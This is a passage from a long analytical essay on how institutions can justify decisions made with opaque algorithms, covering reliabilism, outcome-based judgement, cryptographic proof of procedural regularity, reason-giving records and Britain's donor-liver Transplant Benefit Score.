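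London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. Every patient in those records had received some treatment, so all the model's curves, not only the one for asthma, describe the risk of dying under the usual care. A doctor who has corrected the odd-looking curves may mistake the others for facts about the disease. London proposes stating exactly what a system is for, as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats, and using it only for tasks it has been tested on.

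In a post for the RSA, a British charity, Leonard separates decisions from the predictions behind them. A doctor can explain why she is prescribing a drug by saying that she expects it to cure the patient. The drug's record justifies that expectation, even if nobody knows how the drug works. Similarly, a parole board must explain its decisions, but it only has to justify the predictions it relies on, by showing that the system is accurate enough. At a minimum, Leonard wants the system to be as accurate as a trained person, and he wants no more accurate system to be readily available. This argument works well when a prediction is one consideration among several. When a score nearly determines the outcome, as SCHUFA's did, "we refused you because the system predicted that you would default" explains very little.

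The comparison with drugs is weaker outside medicine. Doctor and patient both want the patient to recover, so they agree on what it means for a drug to work. A lender's model works if it raises the lender's profit, and an accurate refusal doesn't benefit the person refused. Patients can also decline a drug or stop taking it, whereas a loan applicant cannot opt out of being scored.

### What counts as evidence of reliability

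Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the view on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge under which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. Most people trust their eyesight in this way. Computational reliabilism applies the same idea to software. If an opaque system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing the dose it gives is right.

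Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation. Developers verify a program by comparing its results with known solutions, and validate it by comparing them with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis. Developers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only one of its simplifications.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
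- Expert knowledge, meaning specialists' judgement of the system and its results. Durán and Jongsma consider this especially important in medicine.

Expert knowledge can rule out systems that do well on tests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well on a technical test, but experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality, so the program would not count as reliable. To judge this, the experts have to know that the program uses faces, so they need some transparency about the inputs, though not about the calculation.

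Durán and Jongsma doubt that post-hoc explanations can create trust on their own. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to saliency maps and LIME, but it does not apply to Rudin's readable models, which need no second program, or to a counterfactual that a lender has confirmed by running the model.

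Durán and Jongsma also limit their view by saying that trusting a result does not settle what to do about it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of blood poisoning in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the prediction, and the parents can reasonably ask either of them for reasons. In a later reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma discuss the point that reliability is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

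### Judging decisions by what they do

Taylor (2023) gives the most general version of the view in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*. She starts from what people want explanations for, such as checking that a decision was fair, keeping control over their own lives and noticing wider harm to society. Knowing which factor made the difference is not always enough for these purposes. An applicant who learns that she was refused a mortgage because of her short loan history may still wonder why loan history counts. It might show how responsibly people handle credit, or it might merely track how rich they are, which would be a less fair basis for refusing them. She needs to know the reason for using that factor to tell which it is. Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the system does have reasons but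 often keeps them secret.

She therefore proposes that people judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, however it works internally. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face rather than what misogynists feel, so that showing a man harmed women does not require proving what he was thinking.

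Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanation. They serve fairness reasonably well, since Amsterdam discovered the bias in its welfare model by counting wrongful flags. They do much less to give people control over their own lives, because a refused applicant cannot learn what to change from a table of refusal rates. The argument is also weaker where secrecy is the only obstacle to an explanation. A court can order a company to say why it counts loan history, and Taylor accepts that people can reasonably ask for reasons once a company becomes more open.

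### Whether people can explain themselves

Some defenders of opaque systems answer critics by comparing the systems with human deciders. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human deciders are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes, similarly argue that people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

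Psychologists have good evidence that people often do not know why they chose something. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", which might prompt them to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the associated answer from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out the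 causes of their own behaviour from general ideas about what is plausible, much as an observer would.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps immediately and no more than 26% in all, including those they mentioned later. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they had not made. Some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Their reasons were about as confident and specific as the ones they gave for real choices, so a listener could not have told the two apart.

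These were minor choices, and a judge who has spent a day on a case may know more about what swayed her. But the same group later secretly reversed moral statements on questionnaires people had filled in, and many of them then argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

The experiments show that people are unreliable when they report what led them to a decision, not that they cannot justify it. A caseworker may be wrong about why she refused a benefit and still point to a rule and a fact in the file that support the refusal, and the applicant can dispute both. An opaque score on its own gives him nothing comparable to dispute.

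Even if machines are no more opaque than people, it may still be reasonable to ask more of them. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, splits the argument of Zerilli and colleagues into two premises: that opaque machines are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise. For example, a hospital that cannot stop its surgeons' hands from trembling may still refuse to buy a robot that trembles.

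In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that a double standard can be right, and identify two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Scale is one good reason for a stricter standard. A mistake in one widely used model can affect every applicant it scores, whereas loan officers make different mistakes, so someone whom one officer refuses may succeed with another. Another reason is that human errors are more familiar. People know roughly how tiredness and prejudice distort judgement, and appeals and second opinions guard against both, but software can fail in ways nobody thought to guard against. For example, Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

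### When checking can replace understanding

In mathematics, people can sometimes accept a result from an opaque source with almost complete confidence. A recent example concerns 3-SAT, the standard logic problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that there is some number c above zero such that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

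In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the new method, whose running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn for every c, however small, which the hypothesis ruled out. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but considered it safe to treat the hypothesis as false.

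People could accept the proof without following how the AI reached it, because mathematicians had agreed 27 years earlier on the exact statement a refutation would have to contradict. The certificate for Ana's post works the same way.

Researchers still wanted to understand the result. By 28 October, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof designed to be simple, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but couldn't explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked.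 He only really understood that result years later, after working out a different proof with a colleague.

A proof checker can contain mistakes. In July 2026, a release note from Lean (2026) described a bug that let a malicious program get any false theorem accepted. Somebody had already used it, with AI assistance, to produce an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. The episode is a reason to use more than one checker, but it does little to weaken the case for checking.

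Decisions about people seldom come with a statement that anyone can check in this way. "She will repay" is clear enough, but nobody can verify it before lending her the money. "The bank ought to refuse her" has no agreed meaning. The remaining evidence is the system's track record, which is much weaker than a proof.

### One person and the average

If a system is right 99% of the time, it is wrong about one person in a hundred, and its record does not show which one. Leonard replies that an explanation would not show this either. If a lender wrongly expects an applicant to default because she has no credit history, knowing the reason does not let her prove she would repay. Leonard is right about mistakes that come from the uncertainty of the future, but not about mistakes in a person's file, such as the one in the case of the person with amputated feet.

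A system that is accurate on average can also work badly for a particular group. Suppose the system is right about 95% of all applicants but only 60% of recent immigrants, who make up 2% of the total. The 95% figure is close to useless to a recent immigrant.

Supporters of the reliability view can answer that developers should test each group separately. That would help, but measuring an accuracy of about 60% to within three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 cases per group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, so testing all of them would take about a million cases, even if applicants were spread evenly among them. A good trial would therefore name the most important groups in advance and include enough people from each. It would also count how often human reviewers of individual complaints find mistakes, because no test of groups can replace that review.

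### After the test

A system can become less accurate when it moves to a new place or the world changes. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Using a system can also make its predictions false, as would have happened if hospitals had relied on the pneumonia model to send asthmatics home.

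Testing can continue after a system is in use, just as drug regulators keep watching for side effects after they approve a drug. Alex John London recommends testing a system on data from several places before use and auditing it regularly afterwards. A retrained model is more like a new drug than a new batch of the old one, so its developers should have to repeat at least part of the original test.

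For some decisions, though, ordinary monitoring cannot detect the mistakes that matter most to the people affected. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of them. In the earlier loan example, lending to an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.8 costs the lender €100 on average. A large bank could afford to make a thousand such loans, at a cost of about €100,000, but a court could hardly justify releasing a random sample of the defendants it considers most dangerous.

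### The wrong target

A model can predict its target very well and still do harm if its developers chose the wrong target. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money went to Black patients than to white patients who were equally ill, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. Britain's score for allocating donor livers, which counts survival only up to five years, raises a similar question about what to measure.

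Doctors have met this problem with drugs too. In the 1980s, they gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to reduce deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a randomised trial more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

Defenders of proven reliability can reply that their view, properly applied, requires this kind of trial, because it measures what happens to people rather than how well the model predicts its target. For the extra-care program, researchers would compare patients' health with and without it. Someone still has to decide which outcome counts as success, since trial results cannot settle that question. One hospital might want the largest total improvement in health, while another might want to help the sickest patients first, so the same program could succeed by one standard and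 fail by the other.

### When people use the advice

Most systems that make important predictions advise a person, who then decides. Buijsman argues that defenders of opaque systems have overlooked this, and that by their own standard they should care about the final decision instead of the system's accuracy. In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of a system that was right 86% of the time and could change their answers. They were right in 53.9% of cases, compared with 55.5% for people who had no system. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. The difference in accuracy is small, but participants gained nothing from a system that could have greatly improved their results.

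People can also rely on a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates using software. Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate did worse than those whose software was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort. Buijsman believes good explanations would help with both problems, though the common explanation methods have mostly failed to do so in experiments.

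Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system improves the final decisions despite these difficulties, the objection based on outcomes disappears. One way to achieve this is to divide the work differently. A health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues lets software approve the claims that score highest and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without the software's help. A person has therefore made every refusal and can give reasons for it. Another system suggests which tests would settle whether a patient has sepsis, so doctors can explain their diagnosis by the test results alone.

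Testing whether such an arrangement works requires studying the people and the software together. A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software rated the risk, marked suspicious areas and sent most mammograms to a single radiologist. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the group with software and 262 in the other, and did 44% less reading in the group with software. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused symptoms. So the researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screenings, which radiologists had missed or which had not yet been visible. There were 82 in the group with software and 93 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance.

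Breast cancer screening suits the reliability view unusually well because further tests can show whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram has cancer. Lending suits it less well because a borrower who is refused a loan never learns whether she would have repaid it.

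## The view that institutions owe the justification

Tests can show how well a system achieves its objective, but somebody has to choose the objective first. Ana's employer chose to minimise total commuting time, and Boston's planners chose how little weight to give disruption. Software that finds the best option takes such choices as given. The people who chose the objective, the data and the limits can defend those choices even if nobody can follow the calculation, and on the fourth view they owe that defence to the people affected.

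Supporters of this view differ on how much an institution must show. Some require at least proof that it followed its own rule. Others want it to defend the rule, the pattern of decisions the rule produces, or each individual decision.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call the minimum "procedural regularity", meaning that an institution consistently applies rules it has fixed in advance. They break it down into four guarantees:

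- The institution used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controls any random numbers that go into it.

Publishing the program would not provide these guarantees. A taxpayer who has read the code that selects people for audit still cannot tell whether the tax office ran it on her return or an official singled her out. Publication can also do harm, because tax cheats would learn which entries to avoid. Kroll and colleagues therefore turn to cryptography, which lets an institution prove things about a rule it keeps secret. For a lender, a simple version would work like this:

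1. Before it accepts applications, the lender writes its complete rule P to a file. If the rule is a learned model, the file contains all the weights.
2. The lender picks a secret random key k and publishes c = H(k, P), where H is a standard function that turns any file into a short string. Cryptographers call c a commitment, and it works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out P from c, and the lender cannot later produce a different rule that fits c.
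3. For each applicant, the lender publishes similar commitments to her data x and to its decision y.
4. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that P(x) = y, or in other words that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision.
5. If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open the envelopes.

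Every applicant's proof refers to the same c, so the lender cannot have used different rules for different applicants. The lender can also prove particular facts about the rule, for example that a woman's score would have been the same if she were a man. These proofs don't require anyone to understand the rule, so the method also suits opaque models, although Kroll and colleagues warn that it can be inefficient for some applications.

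Lotteries need extra care because reading the code can't reveal every kind of cheating. The United States awards some immigrant visas by lot, for example, and an official could rerun the drawing program until a friend won. The program could have produced the same result in a fair draw. Kroll and colleagues propose calculating all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, which comes partly from sources the official does not control, such as dice thrown in public. Anyone who knows that value can repeat the draw to check the result.

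Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. The coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes could give all four guarantees. So could the agency whose assessor entered "none" for a person with amputated feet, because a proof would show only that the rule was applied correctly to the assessor's mistaken entry. A rule that looks general can also target individuals, since postcode, sex and birth month together may be enough to single someone out.

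### Giving reasons when the rule is made

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg argues that institutions should defend their rules when they make them. In most large systems, different people set the goals, write the criteria and apply them to cases, and they all need explanations from one another.

Her model is the way American federal agencies make regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and supporting data, and invites public comments. It must consider the comments, respond to the main criticisms when it publishes the final rule, and explain why it rejected the alternatives. A court can overturn the rule if the agency ignored an important factor or reasoned inconsistently. Judges often know less about the subject than the agency does, so they mainly check whether it did its work carefully. The prospect of this review gives agencies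 a reason to choose rules they can defend in writing.

Strandburg points out that most of this procedure still works when the rule contains an opaque model. The developers can say which parts of the decision they automated, what the model is supposed to assess, which measurable outcome they used as a proxy, which inputs the model uses, and how officials should combine its output with other information. They can also describe the training data and the test results. Suppose a judge deciding on pretrial release wants to know how likely a defendant is to commit a serious crime, but the developers trained the model on arrests for any crime. Anyone can object to that substitution without understanding the model's weights.

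Opacity is still a problem at this stage because people have to be able to read a rule to imagine unusual cases and see where it would go wrong. Doctors did this when they found the asthma pattern in a readable model. Tests on past cases are a poor substitute when the worrying cases are rare or new.

The officials who apply a rule also need its justification when they have discretion to depart from it. A court can enforce a blood-alcohol limit without knowing why it was set at that level, but a judge cannot sensibly decide whether to depart from a recommended sentence without knowing what the recommendation is based on. A loan officer who learns that an applicant missed payments while in hospital cannot tell whether an opaque score already reflects that. The officer may count the hospital stay twice by adjusting the score, or ignore it altogether by leaving the score alone.

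Many agencies buy their models from companies and sign confidentiality agreements, so they may never learn the reasons for the design. An agency that intends to defend a model has to demand those reasons in the contract. It also needs an audience for that defence. Strandburg cites a study of three American rule-makings in which individual members of the public sent between 72% and 99% of the comments. In two of the three, nearly all of these comments were form letters. She expects organised groups with some expertise to do most of the useful criticism, but they may struggle to keep up with the number of systems in use.

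### Defending the whole system

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that explanations are not enough to make an automated system legitimate; it must also be justifiable and contestable. In their account, a person who contests a decision gives reasons why it is bad according to some norm, and the institution has to answer with reasons why it is good.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, builds on this and lists five things that an institution might justify:

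- the decision in one person's case
- the decision rule
- the choice of what to optimise
- how, and how well, developers trained the model to optimise it
- the system's effects on society, including who gains and who loses

Counterfactuals and technical disclosures deal with the individual decision and the rule. Pamuk wants governments to concentrate on the other three, where officials made choices that ordinary people can judge.

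She is also warier of counterfactuals than most writers. She imagines a child-protection agency telling parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or started mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them, so the explanation would give the state more power over their lives. Her other example is "Catch and Revoke", a policy announced in March 2025 under which the US State Department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Telling students which phrases had led to a revoked visa would mostly teach them what not to say. The public could learn more from how officials had defined support for terrorism, whose posts they had used as training examples, and how they had weighed a wrongly revoked visa against a missed sympathiser.

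Pamuk's best evidence comes from England's A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. The government cancelled them in 2020 because of the pandemic and assigned grades with an algorithm that used each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of the pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. A counterfactual explanation for such a student would have been that she would have got a better grade if she had ranked higher in her school, but her complaint was that the school's past results were holding her down. The government said it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. This let the public connect the losses to a decision by particular people. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant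 in the education department left their posts.

The case shows that people can judge an objective without technical training. It is weaker evidence that the justification itself gave them power, because hundreds of thousands of students received their grades in the same week and could compare them. Applicants for loans or benefits get decisions one at a time and seldom know one another, so they could notice a similar pattern only if the institution published its refusal rates by group.

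Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about a model that helps its staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It has published data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the model reduces racial bias or staff reduced it by mistrusting the model. Pamuk blames the county's officials for not defending their goals and trade-offs in public, where the poor families most affected could question them. A public defence would make clear how much bias the county was prepared to accept and in exchange for what, though it would not settle the researchers' factual dispute.

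### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

Babic and colleagues go further and argue that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. They compare the person judging such a model to an appeal judge. In many American appeals, the judge examines the reasons in the lower court's written decision and does not try to find out what motivated the judge who wrote it. If that judge is a former prosecutor, she may suspect him of favouring the police, but she still decides the appeal on the stated reasons.

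They also argue that understanding a rule does not make it acceptable. Suppose a simple formula for allocating organs is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding the formula would make people trust it less.

The case of Tom, the patient low in the kidney queue, shows how a justification might fail. In this hypothetical queue of 100 patients, fifty are Black, in their twenties and otherwise healthy, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm puts all the white patients first, which leaves Tom, who is Black, in position 57. Neither need nor likely benefit obviously supports this order. Somebody might still defend it by showing that it came from a fair random draw. Babic and colleagues think a draw could be acceptable for urgently needed vaccines in short supply but not, in ordinary circumstances, for organs.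 They leave open how much the procedure should matter compared with the result.

Another of their examples suggests that justification depends more on explanation than they admit. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and as a result refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. To find out which is true, somebody has to learn how the measure works and where it goes wrong. The hospital doesn't need to explain each patient's score to do this, but it needs to know more than that its intentions were good.

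Babic and colleagues would require a justification for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, such as medical care, but not for each trade by a high-speed trading program. For cases in between, they suggest giving a justification on request.

They also disagree with Pamuk about the standard of fairness, which she wants citizens to decide politically. Babic and colleagues object to this general approach because slavery was wrong however many people supported it. Pamuk leaves rights violations to the courts, which narrows the disagreement, but an unpopular group may still suffer much unfairness that is legal.

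### What a refused borrower should hear

Górski applies the argument to individual credit decisions. He thinks a bank that refuses a borrower should tell her the facts of her case and the relevant terms of the law and the contract, and set out the argument that leads from them to the refusal. A list of weights would not do this, and neither would a statement that an AI system took part. He compares the bank to a court that consults an expert. Polish judges usually follow an expert's opinion, but they are not bound by it and cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert has decided the case.

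A bank might write, for instance, that the applicant has €600 a month left after housing and food, that her existing loans take €300 of it, and that the new loan would take another €450. She can check these figures and see that she would be €150 short each month. That shortfall is a good reason for refusing her even if nobody knows how the model reached its score.

The stated reason could still be a pretext. Suppose the model refused her because of her postcode, and a clerk then searched her file for a more acceptable reason. The letter would be true, but the bank might have lent to other people with the same shortfall. An auditor can check how the bank treated everyone whose budget was €150 short. If it accepted half of them, the shortfall does not explain why it refused her, and the bank owes her a further reason.

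Górski suggests that a language model could draft such letters, with a layer of logical rules to keep it accurate. Babic and colleagues think people should not hand moral reasoning to machines, at least for now. A language model can produce a plausible letter for almost any refusal, so a persuasive letter becomes weaker evidence that the bank had a good reason.

### What the institution has to write down

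The possibility of a pretext raises the question of when an institution must have its reasons. Babic and colleagues see nothing wrong with producing a justification after the decision. American courts are stricter with government agencies. As Brandes explains, they judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may expand on those grounds later but may not replace them.

The stricter approach seems better for automated decisions, and it does not require anyone to interpret the model's internal workings. When an institution adopts an objective, data and a cut-off, it can record why it chose them, which alternatives it rejected and who it expected to be worse off. A reason given only after a complaint would then rightly be suspect, because it would be missing from that record.

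For single decisions, Brandes proposes ten questions that a record should answer. The right-hand column shows how a lender might answer them for an invented refusal:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim or request? | Ms K applied for €10,000 over three years. |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | Her income is low, but she has just changed jobs. |
| What material did the decider use? | The application form, two payslips and a credit report. |
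| Who or what decided? | A loan officer, after seeing a score. |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Repayments may take up to 35% of income; hers would take 41%. |
| What was the result, and how far does it reach? | Refused, for this loan only. |
| What does the result not establish? | That she is unreliable, or could not afford a smaller loan. |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Her income stays as the payslips show it. |
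| Can someone repeat the decision? | The calculation, yes; the officer's view of the new job, no. |
| How can she challenge it? | By sending new evidence of income to the review team. |

Brandes derives the questions from four things a reader should be able to do with the record: explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Leaving out any answer makes at least one of these impossible. Without the seventh answer, for example, another lender might take "refused" to mean "unreliable".

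Software can check only part of this. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 damaged versions, each with one defect. The basic format check rejected all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record that had every section but left the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge blank. Further checks can catch blanks and inconsistent dates, but a record that is complete, consistent and false will pass all of them.

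Genuine records can still be false. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who falsified records or classified events favourably. The sealed envelopes that Kroll and colleagues propose would help a little, because they prove that a record existed on a certain date and has not changed since. To check whether the record was true when written, an inspector has to examine the original documents or compare it with a record that an independent party kept.

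Organisations also leave out answers that would help people object. Brandes finds that the standard form for the European Union's database of decisions by online platforms has no place for four of the ten answers: why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can repeat it and how to challenge it. Platforms could have supplied these in free text, but only 2 of the 25 real statements he examined addressed any of them there.

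### Can a good rule leave a person unheard?

An institution might defend its objective, publish its reasons and apply the same rule to everyone without ever considering an individual's circumstances. An applicant who missed payments while she was in hospital may accept that missed payments usually predict default, but still object that nobody took her hospital stay into account. Defending the general rule does not answer that objection.

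Two philosophical arguments support her. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 for a right to explanation based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to understand how an institution makes decisions about them to argue their case and plan around its rules. A justification that satisfies a regulator may not help them do either. David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in *Philosophical Studies* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which require them to handle the evidence about a person properly and give that person's interests due weight. Using an opaque system can violate these duties even if its predictions are accurate.

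Pamuk explicitly disagrees with Vredenburgh here, because she wants the justification to concern the system rather than each individual. She could reply that an explanation of her own case would not help a person much if the whole system is unfair. The hard-working student at a large state school needed the government to drop the algorithm, and an explanation of her own grade would not have achieved that.

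That answers part of the objection. Some injustices appear only when people compare many cases, and groups can fight them better than individuals can. But the applicant who was in hospital has no group, and she would still have a fair complaint even if the system treated everyone else correctly.

A better reply is that she needs a hearing more than an explanation. A list of the model's weights would not make anyone consider her illness either. She needs someone who reads her letter, can change the decision and must give reasons that mention the hospital. This fits the view well, since Babic and colleagues want people to be able to apply for a justification. It also fits much of what Vredenburgh and the other philosophers ask for, although the applicant would still need to know roughly what counted against her to write a useful letter.

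The hearing has to be genuine, and the objection stands unless the reviewer sometimes changes decisions. A reviewer who sees an opaque score cannot tell what it already includes, which is the difficulty Strandburg describes. She could avoid this by deciding without the score, as employees do at the health insurer that lets software approve claims but not refuse them. This takes time, and an institution that adopted software to save time will be tempted to let the reviewer just restate the score in words.

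Hearings are harder when the resource being allocated is scarce. A lender can usually reverse one refusal without affecting its other customers, but a hospital that moves one patient up a queue moves somebody else down. The reviewer then has to consider patients who are not at the hearing and give reasons that she could also give to them.

### Britain's liver score

Britain's formula for allocating donor livers is a useful test because a specialist can follow its two statistical models from start to finish, so it is not opaque in the sense used here. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, has used it to rank many of the adults on the waiting list whenever a liver becomes available. The formula calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

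The score is the patient's predicted survival over the next five years with the transplant, minus the predicted survival over the same five years without it. In symbols,

score = ∫ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, for t from 0 to 1,826 days

where S₁(t) is the chance of being alive after t days with the transplant and S₀(t) is the chance without it. The area under each curve is the number of days the patient can expect to live within the five years. Days after that do not count.

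Two invented patients show what this limit does:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
| Years gained | 27 | 11 |
| Years gained within the five-year limit | 2 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain more than twice as many years, but the older one gets twice the score.

In a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, Attia and colleagues found this pattern in the actual score. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 and over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost equal in the two groups, because most patients in both would live for most of the five years. Without a transplant, the median prediction was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. This 598-day difference accounts for nearly all of the 611-day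 gap between the scores.

When nearly everyone's survival with a transplant comes close to the five-year limit, subtracting survival without one mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die, so the score measures urgency more than benefit. There is a respectable case for that ranking, since many people think a scarce organ should go to whoever needs it most urgently, and also for favouring whoever would gain the most years. But an institution cannot defend the five-year limit by saying that it maximises the years gained, because the limit ignores most of the years a young patient could gain. Long-term predictions are less certain, which is a reason to treat them cautiously but not to count the later years as worth nothing.

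None of the other three views would have exposed this problem by itself. The models are readable, an explanation of one patient's score could be perfectly faithful, and the formula could predict five-year survival very accurately. The scheme could also pass every test of procedural regularity, since it can apply one fixed formula to everyone. To find the problem, someone had to ask why the formula stopped at five years and which patients that cutoff would disadvantage.

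A warning about the score dates from 2015, three years before the scheme began. The procedure Strandburg describes would have required the scheme's designers to answer serious criticism in writing before adopting the formula, and patients could later have held them to that answer.

Doctors also found at least one of the formula's results implausible. The formula could predict that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than a similar patient who did not have cancer, which lowered the cancer patient's score. One possible cause, as with the asthma pattern, is that the records describe people whom doctors had already selected and treated. Unlike the five-year limit, this was a factual error, and the institution would have to correct it whatever principle of fairness it preferred.

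One patient asked for an explanation and did not get one. A general defence of the scheme would not have been enough, because the patient needed to know which facts had entered the score, whether they were correct and how age had affected the result. Since the score came from a formula of this kind, the institution could have provided all of this information.

Defenders of the scheme point out that deaths on the waiting list fell after it began. This is a serious argument, because preventing those deaths is a main purpose of an allocation scheme. But a fall in the total does not show how the remaining deaths are distributed by age, how many years survivors gain, or whether another formula would have prevented as many deaths. The number of deaths also depends on the supply of usable livers, so the formula may not account for the whole fall.

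The draft report of a 2025 review recommended a score based on need and said that the formula should not use age without adjustment. Ranking patients openly by need would be honest about the principle, but it would do little for younger patients if the formula still predicted much longer survival for them merely because of their age. The draft also called for a public calculator and a way to appeal. Patients could use the calculator to check their own details and see what difference each one makes. An appeal would give them a hearing, which a defence of the formula cannot provide.

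## Whether a language model can state its own reasons

If a lender asks a language model to decide on a loan and explain the decision, the model may write that it refused the applicant because her debts already take half her income. This explanation reads much like the letter Górski wants banks to send, and it costs the lender almost nothing to produce. If it is true, the system has both made a choice and given the reason for it. However, a Dutch regulator has rejected such self-explanations.

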